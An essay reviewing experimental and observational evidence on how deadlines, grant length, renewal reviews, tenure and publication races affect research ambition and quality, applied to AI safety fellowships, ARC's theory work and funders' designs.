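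Some questions cannot be answered in ten weeks, such as whether a method will work on models that developers have yet to build. A fellow can still produce something useful in that time, such as a dataset or a measuring tool, and the deadline may well improve it. Meeting the deadline is then evidence of the fellow's skill, but it brings the original question no closer to an answer.

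## Experiments on deadlines, incentives and grant length

Several experimenters have randomly assigned deadlines, pay or grant terms to see how they affect people's behavior. The best-known such experiment appeared to show that deadlines work very well, but *Psychological Science* retracted the paper in September 2026.

### Deadlines for routine tasks

In the retracted paper *Procrastination, deadlines, and performance* (2002), Dan Ariely and Klaus Wertenbroch described 60 people who had three weeks to proofread three documents. A third had weekly deadlines, a third set their own deadlines and a third had only a final deadline. Those with weekly deadlines supposedly corrected an average of 136 errors, compared with 71 for those with only the final deadline.

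Uri Simonsohn, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2026), in *Artificial Deadlines (Part 1)*, pointed out that this gap is larger, relative to the spread within each group, than the height gap between men and women. They also found that 18 of the 20 people with only a final deadline had corrected exactly as many errors in each of the three documents as another participant. They concluded that someone had tampered with the data or made them up. *Artificial Deadlines (Part 2)* reports that someone also altered grades in the paper's other main study, which compared two sections of a course, after a reviewer asked for evidence that the timing of the deadlines explained the result.

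Wertenbroch, who says he never had access to the data, called the evidence convincing and asked for the retraction, which Retraction Watch reported in *Procrastination study by Duke's Dan Ariely retracted* (2026). Ariely wrote in *An Update* (2026) that he could not answer the questions about the data from his records or memory.

*Replication of "Procrastination, Deadlines, And Performance"* (Hyndman and Bisin, 2025) repeated the proofreading experiment with 124 people, randomly assigned to the same three conditions. It found no clear effect of deadlines on errors found, lateness or earnings. People with imposed deadlines submitted 52% of their tasks, the most of any group, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Fewer than half of all participants finished all three tasks.

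This replication could have missed a modest benefit. Hyndman and Bisin chose their sample size using the variation in the original data, which now look fabricated, and their own results varied much more. By a rough calculation, comparing two groups of 41 people would reliably detect only a gap of about 30 percentage points or more in the share who finish. They had run a nearly identical experiment with 120 people in 2024 and found very similar results, which makes a large benefit even less likely.

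Hyndman and Bisin also describe two experiments in which deadlines did harm. Burger and colleagues (2011) offered people $95 to log 75 hours of study in five weeks. Over 60% of those with only a final deadline succeeded, compared with about 40% of those who also had to log roughly 12 hours in each of the first four weeks. Binding weekly targets leave little room to catch up after a bad week. In the other experiment, which Bisin and Hyndman published in 2020, participants could not submit a task after its deadline. Many put off the work until shortly before the deadline, underestimated how hard it was and ran out of time.

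In the replication, about nine in ten people who could set their own binding deadlines did so. Wertenbroch distinguishes the demand for deadlines from their benefit, and Hyndman and Bisin confirmed only the demand. A researcher who asks for a deadline may therefore be wrong about how much it will help.

The tasks in these experiments were routine and involved no choice of problem, which makes them quite unlike alignment research. The experiments are relevant to whether a fellow finishes a project, but even on that question they don't support the claim that interim deadlines raise completion. They also don't test the better argument for research deadlines, that a due date can prompt an early check on whether a plan will work, because a proofreader has no plan to abandon.

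### Pay that tolerates early failure

Ederer and Manso gave people a choice closer to the one a researcher faces. Participants from a subject pool at Harvard Business School spent about an hour running a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds. A letter from the previous manager described a recipe that sold well in the business district. Participants could refine it, or move to a stadium or a school, where they might need a very different recipe. The school offered the highest profits, but participants didn't know that at the start, and moving there raised profits only after large changes to the recipe.

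Ederer and Manso randomly assigned 293 people to five pay schemes. Those on a fixed wage earned the same every round, and those on performance pay kept half of all their profits. The other three groups kept half of their profits from the last ten rounds only, so early failure did not directly reduce their pay. In two of these groups, the experiment ended after ten rounds for anyone whose early profits fell below a set level. One of those two groups received a small payment if the experiment ended early.

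| Pay scheme | People | Early rounds spent away from the business district | Ended at the school |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half of late profits | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| Half of late profits, with a threat of dismissal | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| The same threat, with a payment on dismissal | 78 | 59% | 65% |

The last column leaves out people whose experiment ended early. The group that kept only its late profits, without a threat of dismissal, also made the highest average profits over all 20 rounds. People on a fixed wage were also free to explore, but they worked less carefully. Only 55% of them kept a careful record of what they had tried, compared with 82% of those who would profit later from what they learned. This supports Manso's theory that tolerating failure works best when people are still rewarded for success.

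The threat of dismissal eliminated the benefit of the more tolerant pay, and people under threat explored about as little in the first ten rounds as people on ordinary performance pay. Ederer and Manso tested attitudes to risk separately and found that more cautious people were especially likely to stay with the old location. A payment on dismissal led people to explore somewhat more, but it made no statistically clear difference to where people were selling after ten rounds when those about to be dismissed were included.

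This threat resembles having a fellowship extension depend on early results. Only 18% of the people under threat lost their place, and the rest kept theirs partly by playing safe. MATS's roughly 80% acceptance rate for extensions is therefore weak evidence that its fellows feel free to take risks. The rate could be high because fellows chose projects that would earn them an extension.

The effect depends on how high the threshold is. Ederer and Manso chose a profit level that people could reach with the old recipe. If they had set it higher, exploring might have been the only way to avoid termination. Exploring might also be the only way to get an extension from a programme that refused them for competent but minor results.

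Participants might take a tolerant contract as a hint that exploring is wise. To test this, Ederer and Manso showed another 70 people both the tolerant contract and ordinary performance pay, then had each person roll a die to decide which one they got. Of those who got the tolerant contract, 69% still ended at the school. Huang, Jiang and Li, in *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* (2025), registered a repeat of the main experiment with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry listed it as ongoing in March 2026.

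The experiment differs from alignment research most in its feedback. After each round, participants learned exactly how much they had earned and got a hint about one ingredient or the price. Profit was also the real goal, so they could not mistake a good score on a proxy problem for success. Alignment researchers rarely get such clear feedback or can measure their real goal directly.

Teresa Amabile's diary studies, in which employees described their working days, examine creative work under time pressure more directly. The studies did not assign the pressure at random, so a project that was going badly could have caused both the rush and the lack of ideas. A stronger test would give similar researchers the same open question with different amounts of time, and ask judges who did not know the time limits to rate the results.

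### Hypothetical grants for real professors

In *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, Myers and Tham (2023) asked 4,175 professors at about 150 US universities, from engineers to historians, what they would do with more time. Each professor imagined receiving a grant for any research they liked, with a randomly assigned amount between $100,000 and $2 million and a randomly assigned length between two and ten years. The professors then chose, from a list of five, the two most important changes the grant would let them make.

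The table converts their estimates into the effect of doubling a grant's length or amount, in percentage points.

| Change | Professors who picked it | Effect of doubling the length | Effect of doubling the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make ongoing projects larger | 61% | +1.2 | +1.8 |
| Pursue riskier projects | 53% | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| Work faster | 36% | −3.9 | −1.7 |
| Pursue projects less related to current work | 33% | +0.6 | −1.1 |
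| Make work more accurate or reliable | 17% | +1.2 | −0.2 |

After adjusting for the number of comparisons, Myers and Tham could be confident of only three of these effects. Longer grants and larger grants both made professors less interested in speed, and larger grants also made them more interested in expanding their existing work. Even doubling a grant's length or size had small effects. Changes that funders might realistically make, about 15% to 30%, moved professors' choices by only one or two percentage points.

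Longer grants did not clearly increase interest in riskier research across the whole sample, but doubling grant length raised it by about seven percentage points more among tenured professors than untenured ones. Myers and Tham found this difference by searching across many characteristics, so it needs replication. They also could not assign tenure at random, and tenured professors differ from untenured ones in age, reputation and resources. They plausibly suggest that an untenured professor may face a performance review so soon that a longer grant makes no difference.

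This fits the lemonade stand experiment, where pay that tolerated early failure stopped encouraging exploration once participants could be dismissed. Ederer and Manso observed real choices, though with small stakes, while Myers and Tham asked researchers about hypothetical funding. Together the experiments suggest that giving a fellow two years instead of one will do little to encourage exploration if a decision about their next job still comes after six months.

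In another question, Myers and Tham measured how much money professors would give up for more time. They described one grant lasting two to five years and another lasting six to ten, and asked how much money the longer one would have to provide to be as attractive as the shorter one. On average, professors valued an extra year at about $50,000, or roughly 6% of the shorter grant. They valued a 1% increase in money nearly four times as much as a 1% increase in time.

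In this survey, a longer grant meant more years in which to spend the same money. Most professors have a salary and other funding, but an independent AI safety researcher who lives on an $80,000 grant could not stretch it from one year to two without halving their income. Because they need money in order to have time, a question that trades one against the other would not capture what a longer post is worth to them. The survey therefore does not show that time hardly matters to AI safety researchers.

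### What stated intentions can show

Respondents' answers to this survey had no consequences for them. A professor who said that seven years of funding would make them bolder might still carry on as before after receiving it. Myers and Tham checked some respondents' stated salaries against public records and found that they mostly agreed. This is evidence that people answered carefully, but people who report their salaries accurately may still be wrong about how bold they would be.

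Random assignment protects the comparison from one kind of exaggeration. If professors overstate their boldness because they like to think of themselves as risk-takers, they will do so whether the imaginary grant lasts two years or ten. That would raise the share choosing riskier projects in both groups without creating a difference between them.

Because everyone had to pick exactly two changes, the survey could detect only shifts in priorities. A professor who would take more risks and also expand their current projects might give the same answer for every grant. Professors also decided for themselves what counted as risky, which for some might mean trying a familiar method on new data.

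Only 3.3% of the people Myers and Tham emailed completed the survey. Respondents had publication and grant records similar to those of people who didn't respond, and a statistical correction for who chose to respond suggested little bias. A more serious problem for AI safety is that the survey, like the studies of publication records, missed people who had already left research.

The survey also doesn't measure how a grant's terms affect who applies. Myers and Tham gave every respondent a grant without a competition, to isolate how the terms change someone's plans. They think the terms may have a larger effect by attracting different applicants than by changing plans. A five-year grant might attract someone with a hard question who would never have applied for six months of funding, even if it changed nobody's mind about what to study.

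### How evaluators treat disputed proposals

Researchers choose problems partly by guessing what evaluators will fund. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) asked 313 biomedical scientists who had held grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to each rank four sets of four proposals. The titles and summaries came from real grants, but Carson and colleagues made up 30 reviewer scores for each proposal and varied them at random. The scores were close together for some proposals and more spread out for others.

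The NIH mostly ranks proposals by their average score. The scientists also cared most about the average, but when averages were equal, they preferred the proposal that divided reviewers. An increase of one standard deviation in reviewers' disagreement raised the chance that the scientists would choose a proposal by 1.8 percentage points, from 33%. An increase of one standard deviation in the average score raised it by 18 points.

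Even a weak preference for disputed proposals can matter when average scores are close. Carson and colleagues compare two proposals that both averaged 6.3 on a nine-point scale. Ranking by averages would put both near the middle. Ranking by the scientists' preferences would move the more disputed one up to the 63rd percentile and the other down to the 44th. Across several sets of scores, using these preferences would have changed about 5% of funding decisions.

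Scientists whose own work was close to a proposal had a stronger preference for funding it when reviewers disagreed about it, and those furthest away had almost no such preference. But Carson and colleagues also cite Boudreau and colleagues (2016), who found that scientists judged proposals in their own field more harshly than those outside it, and Lane and colleagues (2022), who found that experts prioritized feasibility when judging proposals in their field, even at the expense of more innovative ideas. An expert on alignment theory might therefore give a bold proposal in that field a low score, but be more willing than an outsider to fund it when other reviewers disagreed about it.

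Budget cuts worked against disputed proposals in a separate experiment by Carson and colleagues. In it, 250 scientists each chose four of ten proposals to fund, and then had to drop one. They tended to drop one that had divided reviewers more than those they kept. When they could instead add a fifth proposal, they showed no preference for disputed ones. A funder that cuts its budget and later restores it could therefore end up with fewer disputed projects than it started with. The Alignment Project's reviewers, who had to turn down most applicants, may have faced similar pressure to reject disputed proposals.

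Again, the scientists spent no real money, so the experiments show only what experienced scientists say they would fund. They don't show whether those choices are good, because nobody followed the proposals to see whether the disputed ones led to better research. Reviewers can also disagree because a proposal is muddled. In AI safety, they may disagree about whether a whole research agenda makes sense, which could make a split score harder to interpret than in biomedicine.

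### An experiment with fellows

None of these experiments involved AI safety researchers. MATS has said it does not want to randomise admissions, but a fellowship could randomise extensions instead. With a cohort of 120, it could pick 60 fellows at random and guarantee them an extension before anyone chose a project. Judges who did not know which fellows had the guarantee could then rate how ambitious each project was, at the start and again at the end.

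With groups of 60, the experiment would reliably detect a difference of about half a standard deviation in those ratings. The guarantee would be fairly cheap. If all 60 people who received it would have applied for an extension anyway and 80% would have succeeded, the programme would pay for about 12 extra extensions. Mentors would need to know who had the guarantee before they proposed projects, because otherwise they might offer everyone the same short projects.

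## Studies of real funding terms, priority races and tenure

In studies of real careers, committees usually chose who got which funding terms, rather than assigning them at random. Much of this evidence comes from biology, where even a short grant lasts for years.

### Howard Hughes investigators and their NIH peers

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a US charity, pays leading biomedical scientists to follow their own judgement instead of a fixed project plan. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared HHMI investigators with similarly accomplished scientists who had NIH grants. According to the paper, HHMI tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success, while the NIH reviews grantees often, wants deliverables defined in advance and is unforgiving of failure at renewal.

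"Incentives and Creativity" compares 73 investigators whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 scientists who had won prizes early in their careers. It uses each scientist's publications, NIH funding, career stage and other records to estimate how likely HHMI had been to appoint them, and gives more weight to the prize winners who most resembled appointees. It then compares how much each group's output changed after the appointments, which removes any difference in output between the groups that stayed constant over time.

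In their preferred estimates, Azoulay and colleagues found that HHMI investigators published 39% more papers than the comparison group and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. The investigators also published 35% more papers that did worse than the least cited paper they had written before their appointment. The team took these poorly cited papers as a sign of bolder projects, because if the selection committee had merely picked brilliant people, there should not have been more failures.

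But people who write more papers will also write more weak ones. The number of papers rose by 39% and the number of flops by 35%, so the share of papers that flopped hardly changed, and the extra flops are weak evidence of risk-taking. Top papers increased much more than papers overall, so higher output alone doesn't explain that increase.

A critique on the blog Nintil suggests that HHMI was good at choosing people. Before their appointment, its investigators already had 2.28 times as many top-1% papers as the comparison group. HHMI also interviews candidates, so it learns things that aren't in their publication records. The statistical model of who got an appointment explained only about 16% of the variation. Another estimate in the same study, less sensitive to trends already under way, is a 43% increase in top papers.

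Hidden selection could produce a gap of that size even if the funding had no effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that everyone in both groups published one top paper a year before the appointments, some through lasting ability and some through luck. Afterwards, the able researchers keep up that rate and the lucky ones fall to 0.3 a year. If 80% of the HHMI group is able, compared with 40% of the other group, the groups will average 0.86 and 0.58 top papers a year. HHMI's investigators would then publish 48% more top papers, and matching people on their past publications would not remove the gap.

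Even if the appointment does have an effect, the length of funding would not be the only cause. HHMI pays each investigator roughly $1 million a year and expects them to spend three quarters of their time on research. Its prestige may also attract the most adventurous students. HHMI laboratories trained about five times as many future prize winners as the comparison group did. The institute renews more than 80% of its investigators, who end up with a median of 16 years of support, and it keeps paying those it drops for another two years.

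The NIH has its own award for people rather than projects, the Pioneer award, which lasts up to five years. *Nintil* describes an evaluation of 35 winners from 2004 to 2006 in which 94 experts rated scientists' best papers, so the results did not rest on citations alone. The experts rated the winners' work well above that of matched scientists with ordinary NIH grants. But the same money spent on randomly chosen ordinary grants would have paid for about twice as many papers. Of the unsuccessful applicants, 80% still pursued at least part of the research they had proposed, with other money or none, but only 24% pursued all of it.

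These results apply only loosely to alignment, mainly because even the "short" funding was long. Azoulay and colleagues put the typical NIH grant at three years, and *Nintil* points out that most now last longer. Schmidt Sciences' call for AI safety research allows at most three years. The HHMI study therefore compares long funding with very long funding, for people who had already made a major discovery. It provides little evidence about the effect of giving a newcomer a year instead of ten weeks.

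Citations are also a worse measure of a paper's value in alignment research. Researchers may cite a paper for years because its benchmark is convenient. A careful demonstration that a popular safety method fails may get few citations, because it can end the line of work that would have cited it. A study of alignment funding would do better to ask experts to read the work, as the Pioneer evaluation did.

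### What happens to risky grants at renewal

A scientist on a long grant may still avoid risky projects if reviewers punish risk when the grant ends. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, examined 103,164 cycles of the NIH's main research grants between 1980 and 2015. A cycle runs from one competitive review to the next. They could not see how risky each project had looked in advance, so they used four measures to infer its risk from the papers it produced.

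| Measure | What makes a grant cycle risky | Renewal rate, riskiest tenth compared with safest |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | A wide gap between its most and least cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | Later papers cite its work but not the earlier work it drew on | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | It combines subjects that the scientist had not combined in the previous five years | 6.9 points lower |
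| Standing out | It combines subjects that no comparable grantee was studying | 4.0 points lower |

These gaps remain after adjusting for the investigator, the institution and the grant. They are large relative to the renewal rates, since the NIH renewed only about 45% of even the safest grants. On the disruption measure, the riskiest tenth of grants were roughly a quarter less likely to be renewed.

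Novel grants, by contrast, had higher renewal rates. Azoulay and Greenblatt use risk to mean uncertainty about whether a project can succeed, and a new idea can carry little of that uncertainty. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, the idea contradicted decades of medical opinion, but the test was fairly direct. They found the bacteria in patients, and Marshall swallowed some to show that they caused inflammation. Judah Folkman's early work on how tumours grow blood vessels was so uncertain and hard to build on that few scientists joined him for more than a decade. By the time others followed, their work may no longer have counted as novel, although it could still fail.

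Novelty and risk of failure are also distinct in alignment research. A fellow who runs a standard lie detector on a model released last week will almost certainly have a new result. A theorist who tries a familiar approach to a problem others have failed to solve may spend two years on old ideas and get nothing. The Alignment Project asked its applicants for originality, feasibility and tangible outputs, which together favour the fellow. A funder will therefore learn little about how well it tolerates failure by counting its novel projects.

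Some penalty for risk may be sensible, since funders want to filter out projects that are merely likely to fail. Azoulay and Greenblatt offer two reasons to think the NIH's penalty was too large. First, it was steeper for inexperienced investigators and in novel areas, where reviewers know least about what a success would be worth and so have most to learn from trying. Second, among the grants the NIH renewed, the riskier ones led to papers that patents cited more often. That pattern would arise if reviewers held risky projects to a higher standard, because only the best of those projects would be renewed. But the comparison is between the average risky grant and the average safe one, and the risky grants that narrowly missed renewal might have been much worse than the average risky grant that was renewed.

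The data contain only grants that led to at least one paper, which leaves out the most complete failures. They also show which grants the NIH renewed but not which scientists applied for renewal. A scientist who had pivoted to a new subject might have let the old grant lapse and applied for a different one, and the study would count this as a failure to renew. It could therefore overstate the penalty for pivoting. On the other hand, every project in the data had already won funding, so the study misses any penalty that reviewers imposed on first applications.

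Of these findings, the steeper penalty for inexperienced people in novel areas is the most relevant to AI safety, because most fellows are inexperienced and work in a novel area. An NIH committee can read several years of an applicant's papers, whereas a MATS reviewer considering an extension has a research plan and a few weeks of work. It is reasonable to expect a larger penalty for fellows, but nobody has measured one. MATS could start by having experts rate the risk in its old research plans, without knowing who got extensions, and checking whether fellows with riskier plans got them less often. This would still miss fellows who wrote safer plans because they expected a penalty.

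### What professors do when the clock stops

Tenure gives professors a permanent job after a single decision several years into the post, so researchers can compare the same people with and without the pressure to earn it. In *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (2024), Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues tracked 12,611 US academics in 15 disciplines for five years before and after tenure. The academics' annual number of papers rose steeply and typically peaked the year before tenure. The peak came at the same point whether people got tenure six years after their PhD or 14, so age is an unlikely cause.

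After tenure, output stayed near its peak in laboratory fields such as biology but fell in mathematics, economics, business, sociology and political science. A professor who runs a laboratory still depends on grants and works with students and postdocs who need papers for their own careers. Tenure therefore removes only one of the time pressures on a laboratory, and it would probably give more freedom to someone doing alignment theory alone than to someone leading an experimental team.

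About two thirds of the professors also took up at least one new topic in the five years after tenure, and about a third dropped an old one, though almost all kept at least one line of work going. Kellogg Insight's *Is Tenure a Golden Age for Research?* (2025) reports that each professor's most novel paper tended to come after tenure, but their most cited paper tended to come before it, and the share of their papers in the top 5% by citations declined.

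Critics of short time limits can point out that researchers waited until they had job security to try their most unusual ideas. This fits Myers and Tham's survey, in which longer grants raised interest in risky research more among tenured professors than among untenured ones. Defenders of deadlines can answer that the same researchers did their most influential work under pressure, and that the more novel work they did once they had freedom was less useful to others.

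The defenders' evidence is weaker than it looks, because the study includes only people who got tenure. Universities grant tenure partly for highly cited papers, so someone who wrote one early, perhaps with some luck, is more likely to be in the sample. Their later papers would then be cited less on average even if they worked as before. Tripodi and colleagues found that the most cited paper falls at a random point in the careers of researchers outside the tenure system. We would expect this whether the tenure deadline brings out people's best work or universities select people just after a success. To tell these explanations apart, a study would have to include professors who were denied tenure.

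Citation counts may also undervalue work done after tenure. Azoulay and Greenblatt note that unconventional research often takes a long time to gain recognition, so a novel paper from the fourth year after tenure may look unimportant only because the study ended too soon. The delay could be even longer in alignment research.

If pressure produced some of the early success, it was pressure from a decision years away. A new professor can spend two years on something that fails and still have time to recover. The study therefore gives some support to a firm review after five or six years, but none to a review after ten weeks. The move toward new topics is more useful to AI safety, because it suggests that some people are holding back ideas. Kellogg Insight reports that the researchers describe their results as general patterns, not as proof that tenure caused the change.

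### Racing to publish first

Competition between researchers causes some of the hurry in research. In *Race to the Bottom*, a study of priority races, Hill and Stein (2025) asked whether scientists do worse work on a project when they fear that someone else will finish it first. Their model, which also appears in an earlier draft (Hill and Stein, 2024), has two scientists who may be working on the same problem and cannot see each other's progress.

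Each scientist first decides how much to invest in starting the project, and a larger investment makes a successful start more likely. A scientist who gets started then chooses how long to work before publishing. More time improves the quality, with diminishing returns, but it also gives the rival more time to publish first and take the larger share of the credit. Both scientists can see how important the problem is, so both invest more in important problems. That makes each more likely to face a rival and gives each more reason to hurry, so the most important problems get the most rushed work.

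A simplified version with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. After m months of work, a scientist has achieved 1 − e^(−m/6) of the quality the project allows, and delay reduces the value of the result at a rate of 3% a month. A scientist working alone should publish after about 11 months, at 85% of full quality. If a rival may publish at any moment, at a rate of 7% a month, and would take all the credit, the best time to publish falls to about six months and the quality to about 63%. Making the problem ten times as important changes neither the best time to publish nor the quality, as long as it attracts no more rivals.

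To test the model, Hill and Stein used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. It records when scientists made progress on each structure and how well the finished structure fits the experimental data, so the measure of quality does not depend on anyone's opinion of the paper. Hill and Stein estimated each structure's potential by predicting its citations from facts known beforehand, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it.

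Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 60% more likely to be part of a race than those at the 10th. Scientists finished the more promising structures more than two months faster, but the quality of those structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

Hill and Stein tested whether structures of promising proteins are lower in quality because those proteins are harder to work on. Adjusting for complexity made little difference. They also looked at structural genomics groups, which governments fund to cover a wide range of structures. These groups have less reason to race, because only about 20% of their structures ever appear in a journal, compared with more than 80% of other scientists' structures. If difficulty explained the low quality, these groups' work on promising proteins should have suffered just as much, but the relationship between a protein's promise and low quality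 was weaker for them. In a separate survey experiment across several fields, researchers who imagined more competition for a project said they would work faster and run fewer quality checks.

Later teams made up most of the lost quality by solving the same structures again. This repetition has been expensive because improving a structure nearly always requires a new experiment. Hill and Stein's main estimate of the cost is $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971.

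Racing is a different problem from streetlighting. The scientists in this study crowded into the questions their field considered most important, then answered them hastily. An alignment researcher who studies whether the newest model recognises tests may face strong pressure to rush from the kind of rivals Bengio's students feared, since several teams get access to the model on the same day and the question is obvious to all of them.

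Hasty work could also do more lasting damage in alignment than in structural biology. A biologist can tell from a structure's resolution that it needs redoing. In the earlier example of the student with 2,000 pairs of tasks, the published scores would not show that the detector had only learned to recognise formal wording. A second team would have to suspect the flaw and spend months on a result that most people considered settled. But speed also matters more in alignment, because AI systems change while proteins do not.

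### Taking the deadlines away

In April 2015 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) let scientists apply to four geoscience programmes at any time of year instead of by two annual deadlines, saying that the growing number of proposals had overloaded its reviewers and staff. *Experiment shows eliminating deadlines dramatically reduces submissions* (2016) quotes *Science* magazine's figures of 804 proposals in 2014 and 327 in the first 11 months without deadlines. That is a fall of 59%, or about 56% if the twelfth month was like the others.

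Other NSF programmes also dropped their deadlines, and Fox, Chandler and colleagues (2022) reviewed the results in *Understanding the Use and Potential Effects of a No-Deadlines Approach*. Submissions fell by between 35% and 63%. The first programme to drop deadlines did so in 2012 and was still receiving fewer submissions nine years later, so scientists had not merely postponed their applications. The mix of applicants by gender, ethnicity and career stage barely changed.

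Some scientists complained about losing the deadlines, which had motivated them. According to the Geological Society, Alex Isern, who ran the four programmes, replied that they now had "365 deadlines a year". Nobody recorded which proposals scientists stopped submitting. They might have been hasty ones that people would have written only because a deadline was approaching, or good ones that people kept putting off finishing.

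Reviewers' scores did not rise sharply, as they should have if only weak proposals had disappeared. In engineering, the share of proposals in the lowest category fell from 35% to 30%, and the share in the highest rose from 13% to 15%. The smallest fall in submissions that Fox and colleagues report is 35%, which would have emptied the lowest category if only weak proposals had been lost. A rough calculation, assuming reviewers kept the same standards, suggests that more than half of the missing proposals came from the better categories. In biology, the share of proposals that scored "very good to excellent" fell from about 29% to 22% over two years. In a cybersecurity programme, more proposals scored at both the top and the bottom of the scale.

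None of this is firm evidence about quality. Fox and colleagues rated all of NSF's own before-and-after comparisons low as evidence of cause, and none of the analyses tested whether its differences could be due to chance. NSF (2022) also warns that a five-week government shutdown in the 2019 financial year, the year of the engineering figures, may by itself have reduced the number of proposals. The evidence for a large and lasting fall in submissions is much stronger, because the fall appeared in several programmes that dropped their deadlines in different years.

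With fewer proposals competing, the share that won funding roughly doubled in one biology division, from 16% to 33%. But for the whole biology directorate, *NSF BIO Shares Updates on ‘No Deadline’ Policy Metrics* (Charalambakis, 2024) reports a steady rate of about 20%. A steady rate with fewer proposals means fewer awards, perhaps partly because the median award grew from $500,000 to $600,000 between 2018 and 2020.

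NSF has since gone further. Granted's *NSF Removed the Materials Research Deadline and Replaced It With a Quota* (2026) reports that most of the funding calls in a batch NSF released in August 2026 have no deadline. In materials research, NSF also allows each scientist only one proposal a year, so it no longer relies on the lack of a deadline to limit submissions.

Machine learning conferences, which have far more papers than they can review well, might also receive fewer if authors could submit at any time, but those authors would not necessarily choose harder questions. Some NSF staff hoped that flexibility would help scientists think more creatively, but the reviewers' scores do not show whether the proposals became more ambitious. NSF removed only the application deadlines. Its grants still ended after a fixed term, and scientists who wanted another grant still had to show results.

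If an AI safety funder accepted applications all year, grantees could apply when they had something to report instead of when a round closed. They would still need a decision before their money ran out. Some funders without deadlines decide within days, but others take more than half a year.

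## Arrangements meant to protect long research projects

A longer grant does little for slow research if someone still evaluates the researcher after six months. To protect a long project, an organisation has to postpone that evaluation or change its criteria. Groups in and around AI safety have tried both.

### Longer posts

MATS's extension gives fellows time to finish work they could not complete in ten weeks. About 75% of the fellows in its four-month extension of 2024 published a paper, a blog post or code. According to MATS, most welcomed the move from exploring ideas to running experiments. They had already chosen their questions by then, so an extension like this should do more to keep fellows from trimming their projects than to change what they study. The extension also creates another deadline. Five months after it ended, three of 18 survey respondents had no paid position, and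 a few fellows had wondered whether joining MATS again was their most realistic option.

Even with the longest extension, a MATS fellow has about 15 months. The Anthropic Residency offers professors, founders and senior engineers six weeks to six months, at a rate of $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Anthropic says that the ability to frame a research agenda and judge what is worth doing increasingly matters most in AI research, but its residents will work on problems outlined by its own researchers. The residency helps people change fields, and it gives tenured professors access to frontier models, but they have much less time for a project than they would at their universities.

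Salaried teams give long projects more protection, because no single researcher has to win a funding renewal. The best-documented example in AI safety is the theory group at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small non-profit in Berkeley. Timaeus and LawZero also each employ researchers to work on one long agenda. Timaeus studies how structure forms inside models during training, and LawZero, which Bengio founded in 2025, aims to build AI that makes predictions without pursuing goals of its own.

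Researchers employed by a non-profit still depend on how long their team's funding lasts. ALTER (2026), an Israeli non-profit that pays Vanessa Kosoy's salary, reported in the middle of the year that her research team had money until about the end of 2027. About 18 months is longer than any fellowship but short for a programme of basic mathematical theory, and the team will have to persuade funders again before the money runs out.

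### ARC's person-year on a false conjecture

ARC's theorists want to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic without waiting for it to happen. *Competing with sampling* (Neyman, Lecomte and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. All three occur together once in 10^18 cases, so someone testing the model on random inputs would need about that many to see it. Someone who understood the model well enough to know that the conditions were independent could estimate each one's probability separately, using about three million inputs in all.

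ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, generalises this. It holds that for any computation that starts from a random input, some "mechanistic" method can estimate the average output at least as well as random sampling. A mechanistic method derives its estimate from the structure of the computation.

In November 2025, Eric Neyman wrote that ARC was making conceptual and theoretical progress faster than at any time since he first interned there in 2022, and he gave most of the credit to a more specific goal. This supports part of the case for discipline, since a more concrete question helped, but nobody seems to have needed a deadline to make it concrete. By May 2026, the team had a method that beat sampling on wide, untrained neural networks. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, Hilton (2026) compared this result to part of the base case in a proof by induction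 and expected the next step, extending it to trained networks, to be much more difficult.

ARC also pursued a stronger conjecture, that a mechanistic method could always beat sampling by a certain margin. This appealed to ARC because AI systems are much better at working with formal properties, such as beating sampling, than with properties that have no formal definition, such as being mechanistic. ARC hoped that searching for methods that beat sampling would also turn up mechanistic ones, and it described the conjecture as a proxy problem.

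The work took about six months and a person-year of effort. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) reported on 4 December, in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample just as the team was about to release its paper. ARC confirmed it in Lean, a language for checking proofs by computer. The team had found several methods that beat sampling on particular problems, but the general conjecture is very likely false. Hilton and colleagues consider this only a small setback for the matching sampling principle. Because they had kept track of how the proxy related to the original question, they could say how much the counterexample affected that question.

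They also call the effort a strategic mistake that they could have recognised in advance, since it was predictable that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

ARC chose this problem without pressure from a fellowship or hiring committee. The question attracted its salaried team, which had a long agenda, partly because it was formal and tractable, as it might have attracted a fellow. Job security may have made a difference afterwards, because ARC could publish the failure and move on. A fellow who had spent the same year on a false conjecture would have had to apply for the next post with that result.

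Short projects can fit inside a long agenda like this one. MATS's *Alignment Research Center (ARC)* describes a stream in which ARC supervises mostly theoretical projects from its own programme. Fellows contribute a few months of work, and the permanent staff remain responsible for the larger question. But the agenda can change between public updates. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, writes that over about 15 months, solving concrete problems clarified the larger aims, which led to further technical progress. As a result, two of ARC's most recent public overviews left out much of what had become central. A newcomer who picked a project from those overviews without talking to the team might have produced a solution the team no longer needed.

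### Publishing at any time of year

Rolling review removes the rush before a conference deadline. TMLR, a machine learning journal, accepts submissions all year and asks its reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested, rather than how important the result is. These criteria should suit a safety paper with a solid negative result. ACL Rolling Review, which serves the main language-processing conferences, separates reviewing from acceptance. Authors send a paper to one of several rounds a year and can later commit it, with its reviews, to a conference. The rounds still have due dates, but missing one matters less.

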